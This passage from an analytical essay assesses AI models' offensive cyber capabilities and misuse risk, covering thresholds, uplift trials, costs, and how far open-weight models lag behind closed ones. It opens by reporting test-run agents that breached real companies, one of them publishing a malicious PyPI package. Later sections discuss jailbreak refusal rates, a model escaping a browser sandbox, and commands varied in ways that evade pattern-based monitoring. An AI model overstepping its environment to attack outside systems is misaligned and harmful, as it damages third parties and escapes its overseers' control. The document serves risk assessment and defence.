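Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had breached real companies. A testing partner's environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and the package reached 15 systems before it was removed.

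Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but this is not a success rate for hacking. Most of those runs presumably gave the model no opportunity or reason to attack an outside company, so they don't count as failed attempts. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many runs included an attempt.

These incidents offer some evidence about detection, which the ranges barely test. InfoCom reports that two of the affected companies learned of the breach from Anthropic, which suggests that their own monitoring had missed it. Hugging Face did not prevent the intrusion into its systems but disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.

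The AISI study of GPT-6 Astra included supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software or services they trust. A language model simulated the entire environment, including the effects of each action. The results therefore show what GPT-6 Astra would attempt, but not whether an attack would have worked on a real system.

The NCSC has also seen a marked rise in more ordinary AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Attackers are running agent software designed for penetration testing with cheap open models, or with model access bought from illegal resellers. Some attacks have breached systems or taken services offline. The attacks used no new vulnerabilities, but the NCSC considers them faster, more persistent and cheaper than earlier ones.

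Those incidents resemble The Last Ones more than Zero Energy, since the victims had known, fixable weaknesses. They confirm that models can be useful to attackers against poorly maintained systems, though the reports don't include how many attempts failed or how much people helped. The attacks used no new vulnerabilities, but the models may still have been able to find some, since attackers who can choose among weakly defended victims have little reason to look for them.

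## What a floor tells an assessment of misuse risk

Attackers who target companies with known, unfixed weaknesses can often manage with a cheap open model, so the harm they do depends on many things besides how well the best model hacks. Someone assessing misuse risk has to estimate these too, and a floor helps with only some of them.

### From capability to harm

Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, while risk is the harm likely to follow once people have it. For one kind of attacker over one year, expected harm is

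harm = n × p × d

Here *n* is the number of attacks attempted, *p* the chance that each succeeds, and *d* the average damage from a success. The model's contribution is the difference between the harm with it (subscript 1) and without it (subscript 0):

Δharm = n₁p₁d₁ − n₀p₀d₀

The assessor adds this up over every kind of attacker. A floor is evidence about p₁, for attackers who can use the tested method against targets like the tested ones. The evaluator's record of costs also gives some idea of n₁. The assessor needs other evidence to estimate the remaining terms.

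| Link in the chain | What a floor contributes | What else the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | Nothing about identity or aims | Intelligence on groups, skills and motives |
| Access and safeguards | A direct figure, if the evaluator attacked through the public product | Tests of the safeguards, and a date for comparable open models |
| What the attacker could do anyway | Nothing | A control group without the model |
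| Affordable attempts | Cost per run and per success | The attacker's budget and the price of getting caught |
| Defences | A success rate against targets at least as easy as the tested one | How common such targets are |
| Harm | Usually nothing | What a break-in would expose or stop |

The same floor can mean different things for different attackers. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 40 per cent of attempts. A state's hacking unit that already succeeds 60 per cent of the time gains no skill from it. But if the unit's staff can manage only 50 attacks a year and the model can run 500 more unattended, the unit gains about 200 break-ins a year. A novice who could never get in alone would succeed in 40 per cent of the attempts they can pay for.

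Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, thinks the first kind of gain matters most for strategic harm. He argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on what cyberattacks achieve strategically, and that AI eases that shortage. The NCSC, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly expects AI to make attackers faster, more efficient and able to operate at greater scale, without changing their goals much.

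An earlier NCSC assessment, covering the period to 2027, judged that in the near term only highly capable states would be able to use the full potential of AI in advanced operations, while most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. That division depends on how much skill an attacker needs to get a good result from a model, and the skill needed has been changing quickly.

AISI did not try to cover the whole chain with its hardest simulated network. It left out safeguards, initial access and a security team, and it didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, as Help Net Security notes.

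### When a result crosses a threshold

Developers often tie their precautions to a capability threshold, a level at which they promise stronger safeguards. Let *h* be that level, *L* the floor, *u* the upper limit from the tests and *g* the allowance for better elicitation. There are three possibilities:

L ≥ h: the model meets the threshold

u + g < h: the evaluator can rule it out

L < h ≤ u + g: the evidence doesn't settle the matter

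A high enough floor settles the question on its own. A low floor can't, because the tests don't supply *g*.

OpenAI reached the unsettled case with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. (A model can meet it by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems or by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets, with no person guiding the steps.)

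OpenAI tightened network and tool access, strengthened protection of the weights, monitored every agentic use of the model, and paused internal work that fell short of the new controls, without waiting for proof that the model was Critical. If the model had turned out to be weaker than feared, OpenAI would have lost some weeks, whereas waiting would have meant developing a possibly Critical model under controls meant for a less capable one.

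On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it took over a hardened browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain root access from an ordinary user's account.

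These successes are strong evidence of the ability to attack hardened software, but the definition requires "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels". The announcement's examples cover one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. Whether that counts as "many" is a judgement, and outsiders have to take some of it on trust. When a threshold is written in words, people can disagree about whether it has been met even when they accept the results.

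The designation doesn't conflict with Irregular's tests, in which no attack on a fully hardened target succeeded. When two evaluators report valid floors for the same model, access and task, the higher floor is the better estimate, and the lower one shows only that its method got less out of the model. Irregular's browser challenge, for example, gave Astra no chance to show that it could escape a sandbox.

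However, a strict rule of taking precautions whenever an evaluator can't rule out a danger would apply to almost every model, so developers have to decide how much improvement is plausible. OpenAI made such a judgement when it rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" rather than "Critical". In July, that model and a stronger one took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The incident shows that a model below the top threshold can contribute to serious harm, though it doesn't prove the rating wrong.

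Meeting a capability threshold also doesn't determine whether a model is too risky to release. OpenAI made Astra available because it believed its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release it. In OpenAI's own test of attempts to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four-fifths. These are shares of test requests, so they don't measure what share of attackers would succeed. Refusals are one layer of protection, alongside automated classifiers and tighter limits on suspicious accounts.

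### What people gain from a model

A model's own solve rate says little about how much it helps a person. That quantity is uplift, and measuring it takes a control group:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

The UK's AISI commissioned the American research institute RAND to measure how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run between September 2025 and January 2026, in which half of the 157 participants could use AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, two versions of Claude, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants faced three chains of challenges, each amounting to a complete attack. The challenges covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

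The estimates of uplift for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

It would be a mistake to read "not significant" as "no uplift". Suppose there were 40 novices in each group, and 30 per cent finished without AI and 48 per cent with it. The standard error of the difference would be

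√(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.48 × 0.52/40) ≈ 0.11

The 95 per cent interval would then run from about −3 to +39 points, which includes both no effect and a very large one. If both groups score close to zero on the harder chains, the trial can't distinguish a model that gives no help from one that gives a lot of help but not enough to finish.

Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but those differences were not significant either. Refusals also hindered participants with AI access. Half of them met at least one, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups.

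RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code agents running Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts containing no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung.

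Both the models and the way people used them changed between the studies, so the comparison can't show how much each change mattered. One agent also used progress that a different model had already made on a target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about systems whose owners clean up only partly after a break-in. That agent's result is also weaker evidence of what it could do from a fresh start.

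*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) helps with the first difficulty because it compares people and agents on new challenges from a single event. The team studied 41 of the 95 players at a 24-hour university CTF, who had a chat assistant offering a range of models. They also ran four agent designs, each with three Claude models. The best of these twelve combinations scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32.

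The players' prompts often limited how much the assistant helped. Novices left out technical details or repeated the same question hoping for a better answer, while an agent wrote its own prompts and ran its own tools. Players who knew little about CTFs but had used AI a lot could still score competitively, and a few beginners used the assistant to learn what they needed. The second-place finish came from the best of twelve combinations at one event, so it somewhat overstates how well agents perform in general. Still, it supports the view that RAND's participants got less from their chatbots than the models could have provided.

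Uplift is easier to detect when people can use the help directly. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, named for unskilled attackers who rely on other people's programs, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight scenarios, some with AI-written code and others with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 1.71). Counting steps also captures progress that RAND's completion rates would miss, though an extra 0.88 steps may not be enough to finish an attack.

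A floor for a model working alone can be far above the uplift the model gives a person, who may prompt badly, run into refusals or already know how to do the job. The uplift can also exceed the floor, as when a model that would fail alone explains the one step on which a capable person is stuck.

The two quantities are connected when the attacker can run the tested agent and leave it to work. If *s* is the agent's success rate and *b* is what the attacker would achieve without it, then the best result available with the model is at least *s*, and

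potential uplift ≥ s − b

The agents solved all of the harder RAND challenges, with *b* close to zero. RAND concludes from this that anyone able to install Claude Code can now do what novices and technical users could not do with the chatbots of 2025. This is an inference, because the researchers did the prompting themselves and did not repeat the trial with novices. But their prompts needed no expertise, so the inference is reasonable, at least for passive practice targets and for users whom the safeguards don't stop.

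### One success in ten, repeated cheaply

You et al. draw a more alarming conclusion from a much weaker result. Their small model succeeded at about one task in ten on Metasploitable 2. They argue that this success rate would be too low for a human paid by the hour, but not for a process that costs almost nothing to repeat across thousands of computers, where even one break-in could matter. The argument doesn't require better models, but it does assume that repetition produces new successes, that enough targets are vulnerable, that failures do the attacker little harm, and that simpler tools couldn't do the same work.

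Repetition produces new successes only when failures are partly random. Let *N* be the number of targets, *v* the share the model can get into at all, *r* the chance that one attempt works on such a target, and *k* the number of attempts at each. The expected number of targets entered is

N × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᵏ]

Two situations can produce the same one-in-ten success rate on the first attempt and then diverge. These are the expected break-ins among 10,000 targets:

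| Situation | One attempt each | Twenty attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Every target is vulnerable, and an attempt works 10% of the time | 1,000 | about 8,780 |
| One target in ten is vulnerable, and an attempt always works on it | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The small model's record looks like the second situation. It got into the same two services in all three runs and no others, so running it again on the same machine would probably have added little. An attacker would have to find more machines with those weaknesses.

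The 10.9 per cent is the share of services the agent got into on one deliberately vulnerable computer, so it doesn't measure the share of computers on the internet that have either weakness. If that share were one in a thousand, *v* would be 0.001 and an attack on 10,000 computers would yield about ten break-ins, however many times the attacker tried each one.

The stronger models' failures look more random. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on the same 32-step network. At that rate, five independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one success, though the owner of a real network might fix the vulnerability after the first attempt.

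What a failure costs depends on whether anyone notices. An attempt is worth making for a money-minded attacker if

p × V > c + q × F

where *V* is the value of a break-in, *c* the cost of the attempt, *q* the chance of detection and *F* the loss if it happens. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent, a break-in is worth $1,000 and an attempt costs $1. The attacker can then tolerate an expected loss from detection of up to $99. Someone probing strangers' servers from a disposable rented machine may risk less than that. Someone who has spent months getting a foothold inside a bank risks far more, and won't want a clumsy agent to give it away.

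Monitoring might detect the small model's repetition, but its exact commands varied between runs, which would make the model harder to recognise by fixed patterns. You et al. tested no defensive product, so *q* is unknown. They seem right to expect the harm to fall mainly on small businesses, schools, local governments and charities, which are the least likely to have monitoring that would catch even a clumsy agent.

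Running costs have fallen so low that they may hardly limit an attacker. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, a model that is cheaper to run doesn't necessarily cost less per success. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the 32-step network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and not especially strong model. If a model never reaches the goal, its cost per success is undefined. On shorter tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro was cheaper per success, at $0.28 per task compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

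The main weakness of the argument, as applied to the small model, is that attackers already have cheap automation. You et al. describe how botnets and exploit kits spread attacks without a person directing each one. An ordinary script can connect to an open bind shell faster than an 8-billion-parameter model can, and with less memory. A model adds break-ins only where the script would fail, and You et al. accept that their model may have added none.

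The RAND agents fit the argument much better. Sperisen and colleagues point out that unskilled attackers used to need someone more capable to write their malicious code, even for known vulnerabilities, whereas an agent can write and run it on demand. They think it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems, or will be able to very soon. With a reliable agent, the cheap-attempts argument no longer has to make up for a poor success rate. The number of reachable, unpatched targets and how quickly their defenders respond then matter more than whether the floor is 60 or 90 per cent.

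### How long a floor stays useful

A floor for a particular version of a model stays valid, because anyone who still has those weights can reproduce the result. But over time it becomes less useful as a description of what attackers have. RAND's human trial, published on 28 May 2026, used models from 2025, and by 25 June RAND's follow-up had shown agents solving everything the participants had struggled with.

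Open weights also change who can use a given level of ability. The developer can't monitor downloaded copies or ban their users, and those users can often undo refusal training. When a closed model is tested without safeguards, ordinary subscribers can't reproduce the result today, but anyone may be able to once an open model catches up.

AISI tried to measure how long that takes. It gave open and closed models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran the models on its simulated networks, then matched each open model with the closed models that had performed about as well.

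| Open model | Short tasks: comparable closed model | 32-step network: comparable closed model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It puts less weight on the simulated networks because it had only a few and because a model that stalls there may lack either hacking skill or the ability to keep a long task going.

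Both ends of the range are uncertain. The practical lag may be shorter, because AISI made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance and thinks its set-up slightly underestimated them, whereas attackers can fine-tune open weights and adapt the scaffold to them. The lag may also be longer. When AISI made the comparison, no open model had yet matched the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and AISI warns that it can't predict whether open models will repeat that jump on the same schedule.

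Kimi K3 shows how much the lag between open and closed models depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model's release date as 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network once, about three months after a closed model first did. But The Decoder reports that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved a full exploit on a set of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on 20.

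Peter Haigh of the NCSC applied a lag of 4 to 6 months to the newest models and concluded that abilities comparable to Astra's will probably appear in open models during 2027. AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months is consistent with this. Counting from September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, gives January to April 2027, and counting from AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November gives March to June. These dates are too early for some of Astra's abilities if the gap closes more slowly on difficult exploits than on simulated networks.

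Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The NCSC's own earlier view that only highly capable states could make full use of AI may need reviewing, given what RAND's agents did with simple prompts.

### Publishing results and helping defenders

Deciding whether to publish a floor also means weighing the risk of misuse. You et al. argue that their paper helps defenders more than attackers. They reason that an informed attacker learns little from it because local models and vulnerability scanners are easy to get, while defenders have hardly any data on how hacking agents behave and fail. The team plans to release the test environment and evaluation software.

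The argument is persuasive about informed attackers. It is weaker for people who don't yet know what is possible, whom RAND thinks developers should avoid enabling. Working software also helps these people more than a percentage does. Research prototypes can also be mistaken for real malware. You et al. mention PromptLock, which the security company ESET reported in 2025 as ransomware that used a local language model to write its attack scripts. It turned out to be an academic proof of concept.

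Irregular published Astra's solve rates but described the flaws the model had found only in general terms, because some may still be present in systems people use and it is disclosing them to those responsible for the products. This protects owners of vulnerable systems while letting readers see the size of the increase. Outsiders can't check the exploits without the technical details, but trusted reviewers could examine the evidence before the flaws are fixed.

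Keeping scores secret would also leave defenders without a warning. The NCSC used AISI's December results to press organisations to improve their security. Aguirre and colleagues want regulators to require developers to report how much their models might help attackers. They also want developers and threat researchers to build a shared database connecting misuse of AI to malicious activity. Such a database would cover the links in the chain that laboratory tests leave out.

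Attack-only tests also leave out defenders' gains. A model that finds a flaw can help an attacker exploit it or help the owner fix it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes internal events where government teams used frontier AI to find over 400 software flaws in public-sector systems, which the public sector then patched. Each fix removes a target, which lowers *v* for every attacker, whether or not they use AI.

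Misuse risk also depends on how quickly defenders fix weaknesses. A separate monitoring service has helped the UK government cut the time it takes to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to 8. If weaknesses appear at a steady rate, the number open at any moment is that rate multiplied by the time each stays open, so the cut would reduce that number by 84 per cent. However, attackers benefit from a new model as soon as they can run it, while defenders still have to test and install each fix, and some systems have no one maintaining them.

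Sperisen and colleagues therefore want future tests to include defenders who can detect an attack and respond. These tests would come closer to measuring the balance between attackers and defenders, but they would cost more to build, and the outcome would depend on the defenders' skill as well as the model's. Anyone reporting a floor from such a test would need to describe the defending team as well as the prompt, tools and budget.

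The NCSC's advice doesn't depend on those measurements. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh tells organisations to take systems off the public internet that don't need to be there, keep track of the rest and who owns them, and fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. These steps reduce the number of targets an attacker can reach. Continuous monitoring raises the chance of catching an attack, while tested backups and a rehearsed plan for isolating machines limit the damage if one succeeds. He also recommends passkeys and better protection for administrators' accounts. Owners of old systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor should take them offline, and until then should assume that someone may already have broken in.
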